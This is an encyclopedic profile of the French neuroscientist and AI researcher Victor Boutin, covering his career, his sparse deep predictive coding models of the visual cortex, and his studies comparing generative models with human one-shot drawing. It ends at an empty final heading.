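# Victor Boutin: from sparse predictive coding in Marseille to explainability in Toulouse and at Brown

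## Who is Victor Boutin and what posts has he held?

Victor Boutin is a French researcher in artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience, which uses equations and simulations to describe how the brain works. He holds a permanent post at the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national public research organization, and works at CerCo, a brain and cognition laboratory in Toulouse. His doctorate, in Marseille, dealt with models of the first stages of vision in the cortex. Much of his later work concerns artificial neural networks and methods for finding out what they have learned. The two subjects share a technique, and Boutin has worked on both uses of it. Neuroscientists model the early visual cortex by rebuilding images from a few learned patterns, and researchers now break down the internal activity of artificial networks in the same way.

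From early on, he wanted ideas to pass between the two fields. On the page *Victor Boutin*, on the website of his thesis supervisor Laurent Perrinet, he describes a plan to identify the principles the visual system works by and use them to build better learning algorithms. He argues that brains handle many different tasks, while the best algorithms are highly specialized. His eventual aim was a single model that could recognize objects, remove noise, fill in missing parts of a picture and generate new pictures, without extensive retraining for each task.

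### From Marseille to Toulouse and Brown

The earliest dated item in Boutin's public record is an MSc in statistics and applied mathematics. He took it at École Centrale in 2011, according to Serre Lab's *Victor Boutin*, a short profile from the laboratory of his later postdoctoral supervisor. The profile omits the city, and France had several engineering schools called École Centrale. His doctorate began in December 2016. Neither this profile nor the pages on Perrinet's and Boutin's sites cover the five years between.

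Boutin did his doctorate at Aix-Marseille Université until February 2020, under DOC2AMU, a doctoral program co-funded by the European Union. Perrinet supervised him at the Institut de Neurosciences de la Timone, a laboratory that the CNRS and the university run jointly on a medical campus in Marseille. Franck Ruffier co-supervised from the neighboring Institut des Sciences du Mouvement, which has a flying arena for robots. Ruffier's role fits the original project, a drone that would obey human gestures, though the main papers of the period were about models of vision.

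Perrinet's site lists three postdoctoral stays after that: with Thomas Serre at ANITI, an AI institute in Toulouse (2021), with Serre again at Brown University in the United States (2022), and at CerCo (2023). The year given for each is probably when the stay ended, since the same list gives 2020 for the doctorate, which ended that year. A second hint is that the publication list on Boutin's personal website, *Victor Boutin*, includes a joint paper with Serre at a 2020 workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so they were working together before 2021.

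Serre is a professor at Brown, where his laboratory builds computational models of vision and compares them with people and animals. In Toulouse, ANITI also lists him among its principal investigators, and CerCo's *Equipe NeuroAI* page lists both him and Boutin as team members. Boutin could therefore move from Toulouse to Brown and keep the same supervisor. According to his Serre Lab profile, Boutin was studying in those years how the visual cortex learns representations that let it generalize a visual concept from a small amount of labeled data.

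### The CNRS post and the conflicting profiles

Perrinet's site now lists Boutin as a permanent CNRS researcher with the grade of *chargé de recherche* (CR), at which most scientists enter the organization. None of his profiles gives the year of his appointment, but available records narrow it down.

The CNRS recruits through yearly national competitions, with a separate jury for each discipline, and publishes the names of those admitted. Boutin is not listed in CNRS's *Concours chercheurs 2023* (2023), which covers Sections 2 to 41, including the juries for computer science and for brain and cognition. This does not quite rule out recruitment in 2023, because the CNRS also recruits through interdisciplinary commissions outside this list, and one of them covers the modeling of biological systems, which would suit a computational neuroscientist. He is also not among the 21 recruits of 2024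 in CNRS Sciences informatiques' *Portraits des nouvelles chargées et nouveaux chargés de recherche* (2025). This is even weaker evidence, because CNRS Sciences informatiques is only one of the organization's ten institutes, and a brain laboratory may well recruit through another.

Boutin probably won his CNRS post in the 2024 competition, though this is an inference. He was a postdoc at CerCo in 2023, and by February 2025 both Perrinet's site and Boutin's own papers listed the CNRS as his employer. New recruits normally start in the autumn after they win a competition, so 2024 is the latest one he can have passed.

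As late as December 2025, Boutin's own website still described him as a consultant who develops generative models aligned with human behavior, and invited inquiries about his services. But the newest paper listed there dates from 2022, so he has most likely not updated the site since about then. He may have worked as a consultant around the end of his time at Brown, but several years of later papers and the CerCo team lists are better evidence of his present job. The Serre Lab profile is also outdated, since it still lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at ANITI.

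Sources also appear to conflict on whether Boutin still belongs to ANITI. On Bluesky, he describes himself as a researcher at the CNRS, "previously" at Serre's laboratory and at ANITI. Yet *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), a paper he and Serre jointly supervised, lists his affiliation as "CNRS, ANITI". Both can be true, because ANITI brings together researchers employed by other bodies. Boutin could have left a postdoctoral job there, which would explain "previously", and then returned as a member of one of its research groups while the CNRS paid his salary.

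The remaining conflict comes from a mistake on Perrinet's site and Boutin's own, which both put Brown University in Boston instead of Providence, Rhode Island. The two sentences match almost word for word, so one is probably a copy of the other, and their agreement is not evidence that the location is right.

### The laboratory and the institute in Toulouse

The CNRS and Toulouse's Université Paul Sabatier created CerCo (Centre de recherche Cerveau et Cognition), which has more than 30 researchers and around 40 doctoral students and postdocs, according to the CNRS job notice *Research Assistant in bio-inspired artificial intelligence*. Its teams study the senses and how the brain combines them, along with memory, object recognition and consciousness, according to CNRS's *Centre de recherche Cerveau et Cognition (CERCO)*. Boutin belongs to the NeuroAI team, which concentrates on computational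 neuroscience and AI. It can record brain activity through the scalp (EEG) or in a scanner (fMRI), stimulate the brain with magnetic pulses, and train networks on its own computing clusters, all of which helps in comparing models with people.

ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, is one of the institutes France set up under its national AI strategy. It organizes its research in "chairs", funded programs built around one or a few senior scientists, and works closely with local industry, especially aerospace. DEEL, short for "dependable and explainable learning", is a related Toulouse program in which academic and industrial researchers from France and Québec work on machine learning for safety-critical uses such as aircraft. Some of Boutin's co-authors on explainability have come from DEEL.

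At ANITI, Boutin is now one of nine co-principal investigators in a chair led by Rufin VanRullen of CerCo. Serre, the linguist Nicholas Asher and the roboticist Olivier Stasse are principal investigators of the same chair. The co-investigators include researchers from Airbus and the software company Linagora. The chair's members criticize current AI models that combine images, language and action for relying on brute force, with billions of labeled examples, while brains learn from far fewer. They propose a remedy based on the Global Workspace, a theory in cognitive science.

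The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that theory in the 1980s. It describes the brain as many specialized processes, such as seeing, hearing, moving and remembering, that run in parallel. Their contents compete to enter a common workspace, and the small amount that gets in at any moment is available to every other process. An engineer can imitate this by giving separate vision, language and movement networks a shared internal code, so that each can use the others' signals. A robot that hears "pass me the cup" could then connect the word with the sight of the cup and the motion of grasping it.

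The chair approaches this from two directions. Asher's track starts from language and works toward perception and action, while Stasse's starts from mobile robots and works toward machines that can hold a conversation about their surroundings. VanRullen works on the workspace architecture itself, and Serre compares perception with and without a workspace. ANITI does not say which part Boutin works on, though Serre's is the closest to his papers. The central hypothesis, which the institute calls high-risk, is that the combined system will be much more efficient than the sum of its parts and will do better even at the separate tasks of vision, language and robot control. The chair also promises new explainability methods for computer vision, which is where the program best fits Boutin's own interests.

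### Dictionaries, generative models and explanations

Three technical ideas recur throughout Boutin's work. The oldest is the *dictionary* with its *sparse code*. A piano has 88 keys, and a chord uses three or four of them. You can describe the chord to another pianist by naming those keys and how hard to strike each one, and its sound is very nearly the sum of the separate notes. The keyboard is the dictionary, each key is an *atom*, and the short list of keys and forces is the sparse code. For images, the atoms are small patterns, such as an edge at a certain angle. An algorithm learns these patterns from many pictures, whereas a piano's keys are fixed.

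Perrinet (2026), in *Neurosciences and sparsity*, a set of lecture slides that uses a 2021 paper by Boutin as an example, writes the task as the search for the weights *a* that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\Big(I[x,y]-\sum_{i=1}^{K} a[i]\,\phi[i,x,y]\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}|a[i]|$$

Here *I* is the image, with one brightness value for each pixel position (*x*, *y*). The dictionary has *K* atoms, where φ[*i*] is the *i*-th atom and *a*[*i*] is its weight. The first term measures how far the rebuilt image is from the real one. The second term penalizes any use of atoms, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To learn the dictionary, an algorithm alternates between finding good weights for the current atoms and adjusting the atoms to fit the images better.

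The most literal penalty is a fixed amount for every atom with a nonzero weight, and Perrinet starts from that version. In general it is very hard to minimize, because *K* atoms allow 2<sup>*K*</sup> possible selections. Penalizing the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights instead gives a problem with no false minima, which standard methods can solve, and it still sets many weights to exactly zero. For example, with a single atom scaled to length one, the best weight depends on *c*, the atom's match with the image, meaning the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products. For positive *c* the best weight is *c* − λ, or zero if *c* is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, an atom that matches at 0.3 gets a weight of zero, and one that matches at 2 gets a weight of 1.5. The fixed penalty would have left that second weight at 2, whereas the absolute-size penalty makes every nonzero weight somewhat too small.

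A *generative model* learns how data are distributed and can produce new examples. Its counterpart, a *discriminative* model, learns only to tell categories apart. Many people can tell spoken Spanish from Portuguese by a few characteristic sounds without being able to say a sentence in either. A speaker of Portuguese knows what the language as a whole is like, and can produce sentences that nobody has said before. In symbols, for an image *x* and a label *y*, the discriminative model learns *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of the label given the image. A generative model of images learns *p*(*x*), how probable the image is in the first place. Chang Ortega and colleagues connect the two through a basic identity of probability:

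$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

A joint model of images and labels has to do both jobs, and one can train a single network with more emphasis on either term.

Vision researchers also apply this distinction to the brain, and they disagree about which account is right. In the discriminative account, visual processing runs one way, from the eye to a label. The brain in the generative account uses an internal model of the world to interpret what reaches the eye, and higher areas send expectations back to lower ones. Boutin favors the generative account, writing on his website that one aim of the brain's computation is to "create, train and refine a generative model of the world". This view underlies both his models of the cortex and his later experiments, in which people and machines draw new versions of a shape they have seen once.

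*Explainability* is research on methods that show people how a network reaches its output. Suppose a phone's photo app labels a picture of a husky "wolf". An *attribution method* scores every region of the photo by how much it contributed to that label, and the highest scores might fall on the snow around the dog. The owner then knows which part of the photo mattered, but has to guess whether the network responded to whiteness, winter light, or the texture of snow. A *concept method* tries to identify what the network responded to. It looks for directions in the network's activity that correspond to patterns a person can recognize, and can show that "snow" was strongly active and counted toward "wolf".

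One way to find such concepts is to reuse the sparse coding formula, with *I* standing for the network's activations in response to an image instead of the image's pixels. Each atom φ is then a candidate concept. The algorithm guarantees only that a few atoms rebuild the activations well, so someone still has to look at the images that activate an atom most strongly and judge whether they have anything recognizable in common.

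## What did he work on in Marseille?

Boutin's doctorate began as a robotics project titled "Controlling an aerial robot by human semaphore gestures using a bio-inspired neural network". The original plan, described on Perrinet's page *Victor Boutin*, was for a search-and-rescue drone that would follow a rescuer's arm signals. Pilots usually fly drones from a ground station, which is too slow in an emergency. The drone had to carry all its electronics, from an artificial retina to the propeller controls, and recognize gestures on board fast enough to react in real time. It would use event-based vision, in which each camera pixel sends a signal only when the brightness at that point changes.

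The robot gradually disappeared from Boutin's work. In November 2017, Boutin, Ruffier and Perrinet (2017) still gave a talk called *Unsupervised learning applied to robotic vision*. A year later, *Unsupervised Hierarchical Sparse Coding algorithm inspired by Biological Vision* (Boutin, 2018) started from the brain's problem of working out what caused the signals it receives from the senses. The three main papers that followed contain no drone and no gestures. Unsupervised learning probably links them to the drone project, since a drone that recognizes gestures first needs a good internal code for images, which an algorithm can learn without labels. Perrinet's page still lists the doctorate under the drone title. It mentions an online thesis manuscript and a talk at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, but omits the final title, the jury and the date of the talk.

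### Sparse coding and predictive coding in the visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first cortical area to process most signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons responds to a small patch of the scene, called its *receptive field*, and prefers a certain pattern there. *Simple cells* prefer an edge or bar at a particular angle. In the mid-1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered an explanation. They ran a sparse coding algorithm on natural photographs, and the atoms it learned were short edges at various angles, very like the patterns that simple cells prefer. The algorithm learned edges without having them built into its formula, because photographs are full of contours and a contour can be rebuilt from just a few edge-shaped atoms.

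Their network had a single layer, whereas the visual cortex is a chain of areas. V1 passes signals to V2, V2 passes them to other areas, and many connections run backward. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a function for this feedback. In their theory, *predictive coding*, the higher area sends down a prediction of the lower area's activity, and the lower area sends up only the error, which is used to correct the prediction. This explained why some V1 neurons respond strongly to a short bar but more weakly when the bar extends beyond their receptive field. The higher area can predict the middle of a long line from the rest of it, so little error remains. Rao and Ballard's model was tiny, with 20 neurons in the first layer and 32 in the second, and they trained it on patches from five images.

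### How SDPC joins the two

Sparse Deep Predictive Coding (SDPC), the model at the center of Boutin's doctoral work, uses sparse coding within each layer and predictive coding between layers. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system*, write the quantity that layer *i* minimizes as:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \gamma_{i-1} - D_i^{T}\gamma_i\rVert_2^2 + \frac{k_{FB}}{2}\lVert \gamma_i - D_{i+1}^{T}\gamma_{i+1}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_i\lVert\gamma_i\rVert_1$$

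Here γ<sub>*i*</sub> is the activity of the neurons in layer *i*, *D*<sub>*i*</sub> is the layer's dictionary, and γ<sub>0</sub> is the image. The first term is the reconstruction error. The first layer reconstructs the image, and the second reconstructs the activity of the first. The middle term is the feedback, which grows with the gap between a layer's activity and the prediction from the layer above, and is weighted by *k*<sub>FB</sub>. The top layer lacks this term because it has no layer above it. The last term is the sparsity penalty. Activities cannot be negative, so they can be read as firing rates.

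Like other sparse coding algorithms, SDPC alternates between updating activities and updating dictionaries, but it updates the dictionaries only after the activities of both layers have settled together. Each dictionary update depends only on the activity of the two layers that the dictionary connects. This is closer to how synapses are thought to learn than the usual training of deep networks, where one global error drives every update.

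An invented example with a single neuron shows what feedback does. Let *x* be the neuron's input, *p* the prediction from above, *k* the feedback strength and *a* the activity. The loss is then ½(*x* − *a*)² + ½*k*(*a* − *p*)² + λ*a*, and setting its slope to zero gives:

$$a=\max\left(0,\ \frac{x+kp-\lambda}{1+k}\right)$$

With an input of 0.3, a prediction of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.4, the neuron stays silent without feedback because the input is smaller than the penalty. Feedback activates it, raising its activity to 0.35 at *k* = 1 and 0.62 at *k* = 4. This could happen where a shadow hides part of a contour. Feedback can also reduce a neuron's activity. With an input of 0.6, a prediction of zero and the same penalty, the activity falls from 0.2 without feedback to 0.1 at *k* = 1. As the feedback strength *k* grows, the activity approaches the prediction whatever the input.

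### What feedback adds to the computation

With *k*<sub>FB</sub> at zero, SDPC becomes a stack of independent sparse coding layers. In *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2020), Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues compared such a stack with a two-layer model with a feedback strength of 1. They trained both on four image sets (varied photographs, handwritten digits and two collections of faces), using the same settings for each model, and ran every simulation seven times from different random dictionaries.

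They compared the models by adding together the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties of both layers. The feedback model had the lower total in every simulation. On one of the face collections, the difference ranged from 10.6% to 19.9%, depending on the penalties. The large improvement was in the second layer's reconstruction error. When they varied the first layer's penalty, this error was on average 42% lower for digits and 73% lower for the other face collection, with the remaining two sets in between. The first layer's error rose or fell by no more than 7%. With feedback, the first layer settles on activity that the second can reconstruct much more accurately, while representing the image about as accurately as before.

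Much of the reduction in total loss follows from the algebra, though Boutin and colleagues found it surprising that an extra constraint should lower it. At a feedback strength of 1, the first layer's loss contains every part of the total loss that depends on its activity, so the two layers jointly minimize the total. An independent first layer minimizes only its own part. If both models had the same dictionaries, the feedback model could not end up with a higher total. The experiment adds a measurement of the difference once each model has learned its own dictionaries.

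The speed results are more informative because the algebra does not guarantee them. The feedback model took fewer iterations to settle in every simulation and reached its lowest loss earlier in training. Its second-layer atoms also seemed more general. On one set of faces, its least-used atom was active 0.30% of the time, compared with 0.16% in the independent stack, where some atoms looked fitted to particular faces. The study covered only two-layer networks and one algorithm for finding the activities.

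### SDPC as a model of V1 and V2

Boutin wrote the 2021 paper with Perrinet, Ruffier, the doctoral student Angelo Franciosini and Frédéric Chavane, a neuroscientist at Perrinet's institute. They treated the two layers as V1 and V2, and trained one network on 5,000 natural images and another on 721 standardized portraits. Each network repeats its 64 first-layer and 128 second-layer patterns across the whole image, so the one for natural images had about 500,000 neurons in V1 and 800,000 in V2.

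The V1 layer learned mostly edges, as Olshausen and Field's model had. The V2 layer learned patterns about three times as wide. These were longer edges for natural images, but for portraits they included eyes, noses and mouths, probably because every portrait shows a centered face from the same angle.

The team then varied the feedback from 0 to 4 without retraining. Going from 0 to 1 raised the percentage of active V1 neurons by 8.7% on natural images and 4.7% on faces. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The one-neuron formula may explain the rise, since a positive prediction can lift a silent neuron over the threshold, and a prediction of zero weakens an active neuron without silencing it.

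Their main interest was *contour integration*, the way people see separate bits of edge as one line. Psychologists describe it with an *association field*, in which an edge groups most readily with neighbors that continue it along a straight line or a smooth arc. To look for this pattern in the model, Boutin and colleagues built *interaction maps*. For each edge angle, they found the ten V1 neurons that responded most strongly and extracted the 9-by-9 neighborhood around each. They compared the activity there with the average elsewhere and computed the dominant angle at every position. They then averaged the maps over 1,200 images.

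The maps resembled association fields even without feedback. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2019), in a preprint with the same title as the 2021 paper, report that neighbors in line with the central edge deviated from its angle by a median of 9°, and those to its sides by 13°. Elsewhere in the image the median was 43°, close to the 45° that random angles would give. Feedback therefore does not create this arrangement. The team hypothesizes that the arrangement reflects natural images, where edges tend to continue.

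Feedback did sharpen it, raising activity along the line of the edge by 16% at strength 1 and by 25% at strength 4, compared with no feedback. Activity in the center fell by 28% and 34%, the effect Rao and Ballard had modeled. To the sides, activity fell slightly and the angles moved closer to that of the central edge. In experiments on monkeys, feedback likewise raises the activity of V1 neurons on a contour and lowers it on the background. The team did not fit the model to recordings, so the comparison covers only the direction of these effects.

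By themselves, effects from outside the receptive field are weak evidence for feedback. Zhu and Rozell (2013) had already obtained many kinds of them from a single sparse coding model in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding in a Dynamical System*. SDPC lets researchers change only the feedback and see what else changes, which is hard to do in an animal. But it cannot show how much of the effect in a real V1 comes from V2 and how much from connections within V1.

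In the last test, the team added increasing amounts of random noise to the images and scored how closely the V1 layer's reconstruction matched the clean original, with 1 meaning identical. At the strongest noise, the noisy natural images scored 0.02, and their reconstructions scored 0.03 without feedback, 0.05 with feedback at strength 1 and 0.06 at strength 4. For faces, the scores were 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. The team had trained the network only on clean images, so its ability to remove noise is a by-product of the design. Feedback at strength 4 roughly doubled the reconstruction score, a statistically significant difference, but a reconstruction that scores 0.07 still looks little like the original.

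Stronger feedback made the model's reconstructions of clean images slightly worse. In the human experiments that Boutin and colleagues cite, feedback helped people recognize degraded pictures but made no difference for clear ones. The researchers think the results differ because their model's feedback strength is fixed, whereas the brain may raise it when the input is uncertain. They suggest letting the model set the strength separately for each image.

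### Where the model departs from a brain

Boutin and colleagues point out other differences between their model and the brain. The model copies the same connection strengths to every position in the visual field, which a real cortex is unlikely to do, although they cite work in which local connections learned similar patterns without copying. The algorithm makes neurons within a layer compete, but does not learn the sideways connections that would carry out this competition in V1. The model also computes only the most likely activities, whereas in some broader theories the brain estimates a range of possibilities.

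Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects and predicts laminar neural dynamics*, argue that sparse coding models explain some effects of context but not how real neurons produce them, because only neurons with overlapping inputs interact in these models. Their alternative adds long-range connections within V1. The objection applies only partly to SDPC, because its V2 neurons cover a larger area and can link V1 neurons that are further apart. Recordings from animals would be needed to decide whether the influence of context travels within V1 or through V2.

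### Pooling and the differences between species

The last paper from this collaboration appeared in 2022, when Boutin was already working with Serre. Boutin is the first author, but the project was shared. Franciosini, Boutin and Perrinet (2019) had presented early work on the subject in a conference abstract, *Modelling complex cells of early visual cortex using predictive coding*, and Franciosini (2021) describes an article with the same findings in his thesis summary, *Soutenance de thèse Angelo Franciosini*.

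Besides simple cells, V1 contains *complex cells*. Both respond most to bars at a certain angle, but a simple cell responds only if the light and dark bars are also in exactly the right place (the *phase*), while a complex cell responds wherever they fall in its receptive field. In cats and monkeys, neighboring V1 neurons respond most to similar angles, forming an *orientation map* with *pinwheels*, points where all the angles meet. Mice have complex cells but no such map, which is a problem for models that produce the two together.

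In *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity across species* (2022), Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues treated both SDPC layers as parts of V1 and inserted pooling between them. Pooling passes on only the strongest response in a small group of neurons. The group can contain neurons with the same pattern at neighboring positions, or neurons with different patterns at one position. To group different patterns, the team arranged them on a ring or a grid and pooled neighbors. For each type of pooling, they trained 36 networks of different sizes on natural images.

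| What the network pools | Orientation map in first layer | Complex cells in second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | No | Up to 60% |
| Patterns only (grid) | Yes, but phase is mapped too, unlike in animals | Almost none |
| Positions and patterns (ring) | Yes | Up to 100% |
| Positions and patterns (grid) | Yes | Many in small networks, fewer in large ones |

One change to the model thus yields either a mouse-like or a cat-like V1. As in real animals, the maps contained pinwheels whose density did not depend on the size of the network. When the team removed the feedback, the map disappeared. They suggest this is because the second layer receives only one value from each group, and can predict it best when the group's members prefer similar angles. The map is only partly spontaneous, because the researchers gave the patterns neighbors on a ring or grid, and learning determined just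 which patterns ended up side by side.

The model also implies that animals without orientation maps should have fewer complex cells. That holds for mice and rabbits but not for squirrels, which have no map but have about as many complex cells as other mammals. Boutin and colleagues mention this exception, which means that this kind of pooling cannot fully explain why some species have more complex cells than others. Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, review other possible reasons why species differ, including the number of cells in V1, the layout of the retina, the connections from the thalamus and evolutionary descent. The pooling study cannot rule these causes out, because its networks learned from the same photographs and had no retina or thalamus that could differ between species.

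## How has he compared generative models with people?

Boutin's view that the brain builds a generative model of the world raises the testable question of which artificial generative models behave most like people. He has worked on this question since 2020, first with Serre and later also with VanRullen. He began with the predictive coding of his doctorate and soon moved to drawing, where researchers can score pictures by people and machines in the same way.

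### From predictive coding to autoencoders

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a generative model with two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the *latent code*, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. The encoder gives a range of plausible codes instead of a single one, and training keeps these ranges close to a standard bell curve. Decoding a random code drawn from that curve then produces a new image.

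Boutin, Zerroug and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative VAE as a predictive brain model for out-of-distribution generalization*, showed that the predictive coding loss is a special case of the VAE loss. For an image *x*, a VAE minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{VAE} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z)}[\log p(x\mid z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here *q*(*z*) is the range of codes for this image and *p*(*z*) is the bell curve. The first term penalizes codes that rebuild the image badly. The second, the *KL divergence*, penalizes a range that strays from the bell curve. Now let the range shrink to a single code *z*\*, and assume that errors in the rebuilt image also follow a bell curve of fixed width. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes:

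$$\mathcal{L}_{PC} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_x^2}\lVert x-\mu(z^*)\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\sigma_p^2}\lVert z^*-\mu_p\rVert^2$$

In this formula, μ(*z*\*) is the decoder's image, μ<sub>*p*</sub> is the center of the bell curve for codes, and the two σ are the widths. This is Rao and Ballard's loss, which adds the error in predicting the image to the distance between the code and its expected value. The constant grows without limit as the range shrinks, but it does not depend on *z*\*, so the best code stays the same. Predictive coding therefore uses one best guess, while a VAE also represents how uncertain the guess is.

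A VAE's encoder also produces the code in one pass, whereas predictive coding improves it for each image in many small steps. An *iterative VAE* starts from the encoder's guess and then refines it. Boutin and colleagues trained all these models on clean handwritten digits and tested them on digits with noise, specks or blur. A classifier trained only on clean digits then labeled each model's reconstruction. The iterative VAE did best, and the plain VAE fell further behind the iterative models as the noise increased. Unusual digits needed more steps, which the team compared with people's slower responses to stimuli that are hard to see. They left testing this against human data for later.

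Later work gives more support to the refinement than to the encoder's first guess. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes a spiking network that has no encoder and finds its code entirely through repeated updates. It generalized better than several VAEs that combine an encoder with refinement. Those VAEs stopped improving or became unstable outside their training conditions. The spiking network differs from Boutin's models in other ways, so this is not a direct retest.

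### The one-shot drawing test

In one-shot drawing, a person or model gets a single picture of a new category, the *exemplar*, and produces new drawings of the same category. The drawings should be recognizable, but they should also vary, since exact copies of the exemplar would be recognizable too. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) turned these two criteria from experiments on human drawing into scores for machines.

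They used existing human drawings from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets with 20 drawings of each. The models trained on all but three characters per alphabet, leaving 150 for the test. For each test character, the model received the most typical human drawing as its exemplar and generated variations.

To measure *diversity*, a network called SimCLR converts each drawing into a list of features. SimCLR learns without labels, by giving similar features to altered versions of the same picture. For *N* drawings *v*<sub>*i*</sub> with features *f*(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>), diversity is their standard deviation:

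$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(v_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(v_k)\Big)^2}$$

*Recognizability* is the accuracy of another network, a Prototypical Net, in classifying the drawings. The network gets one example of each of 20 characters and assigns every new drawing to the nearest example. No person judges the drawings. The team checked that the scores did not depend too much on the choice of network. Diversity scores from a different feature network correlated at 0.86 with the originals, and the accuracies of two different classifiers correlated at 0.62.

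The study compared VAEs with *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The GANs drew recognizable characters that hardly varied, while the VAEs' characters varied more but were harder to recognize. The Neural Statistician, a VAE that learns to summarize what several examples of a category have in common, matched people most closely. Raising the number of examples per category in training from 2 to 20 increased its recognizability from 53% to 96% and halved its diversity. With 20 examples, its best version came very close to the human scores.

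That was an easy target, however, because Omniglot's participants were told to copy each character as accurately as possible. Boutin and colleagues acknowledged that such drawings do not reflect human creativity and suggested using freer ones.

### Diffusion models and the remaining gap

In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) built QuickDraw-FS, a new collection of drawings from an online game in which players have less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. They split categories such as "clock", which can mean a dial or a digital display, into separate visual concepts. This gave 665 concepts with 500 drawings each, and they kept 115 of the concepts for testing.

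They also added *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. *Guidance* strengthens the exemplar's influence on these steps. With exemplar *y* and guidance strength γ, each step follows the direction:

$$(1+\gamma)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)-\gamma\,\nabla_x\log p(x)$$

The first part moves the picture toward what is likely given the exemplar, and the second moves it away from what is common to all drawings. The team trained more than 2,500 models across the two collections. On both, the diffusion models came closer to people than the GANs and VAEs did.

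Boutin and colleagues also used a finer measure, the *originality* of a single drawing, which is its distance from the exemplar in SimCLR's features. They sorted the drawings of each concept into ten groups by originality and measured recognizability in each. At an originality of 0.75, people's drawings were 96% recognizable, compared with about 92% for a guided diffusion model and 87% for an unguided one. Doubling the guidance brought the model's recognizability close to people's at low originality, but the model no longer produced the most original drawings.

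To look for a reason, the team had 102 people mark the parts of a drawing that matter for recognizing it, and derived similar maps from the guided model. People marked fewer and smaller areas. On a cat, for example, they marked the ears, while the model emphasized the whole outline of the head. The researchers speculate that people can be inventive because they keep a few features that identify the object and let the rest vary. The maps fit this idea, but the study did not test it by changing which features a model relies on.

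Another weakness of the comparison is that the players were given only a word and the models only an exemplar. Someone who reads "cat" can use everything they know about cats, which may explain part of the human lead in original drawings. Boutin and colleagues note that people also generalize well from meaningless shapes, but that result comes from a different experiment and does not show how much prior knowledge contributed to this gap.

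### Which codes make drawings more human

In *Latent Representation Matters* (2024), Boutin, Mukherji, senior author VanRullen and colleagues next used *latent diffusion models*, in which an autoencoder compresses each drawing into a code and the diffusion model works on the codes. They asked whether better-organized codes would lead to more humanlike drawings. They added *regularizers*, extra terms in the autoencoder's training that shape the codes, and varied the strength of each. The distances below measure how far a model is from people on a plot of originality against recognizability.

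| Regularizer | Effect on the codes | Smallest distance to people |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Keeps them near a bell curve | Not given; recognizability barely above no regularizer |
| Vector quantization | Replaces each with the nearest entry in a codebook | Not given; recognizability barely above no regularizer |
| Classification | Separates the training categories | 0.15 |
| SimCLR | Groups altered versions of one drawing, apart from other drawings | 0.12 |
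| Barlow | Keeps altered versions alike and reduces overlap between the code's numbers | 0.08 |
| Prototype | Places drawings near their exemplar | 0.04 |

Combining the prototype regularizer with Barlow or KL brought the drawings even closer to people's. The prototype model's importance maps correlated best with the human ones, followed by the Barlow model's. Boutin and colleagues concluded that the gap between models and people in one-shot drawing was "almost closed".

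The scores alone do not justify such a strong conclusion. The prototype regularizer uses the same training objective as the Prototypical Net used to score recognizability, so the winning model was trained on something very close to the scoring criterion. Boutin and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the same networks are used to score people and machines, but only the machines had this training. Each reported distance also comes from whichever of several regularization strengths brought the model closest to people. The importance maps are stronger evidence because they come from human participants, though they cover only 25 categories.

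These results come from small networks that drew sketches 48 pixels wide, so they do not show what today's large image generators can do. Machines have done less well in tests of broader creativity. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) report that people still do better.

### What he means by alignment

Boutin himself was more cautious in a February 2025 seminar. In the CONECT abstract, *Reverse Engineering Human Generalization using Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that the gap between people and machines has started to close but that qualitative differences remain because they use different visual strategies. He presents the drawing studies as part of a wider program on *generalization*, the ability to apply past experience to new things. Cognitive scientists suggest that the brain does this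 with a flexible representation of what it senses and a generative model of its surroundings. Boutin models both with deep networks and compares them with people. He hopes to explain human generalization and to build AI systems "better aligned with human behavior".

Boutin uses "aligned" to mean that a model resembles people in what it perceives, draws or gets wrong. In AI safety, the word usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend, so a model that draws exactly as people do is not necessarily any safer.

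### Energy-based models and the 2026 study

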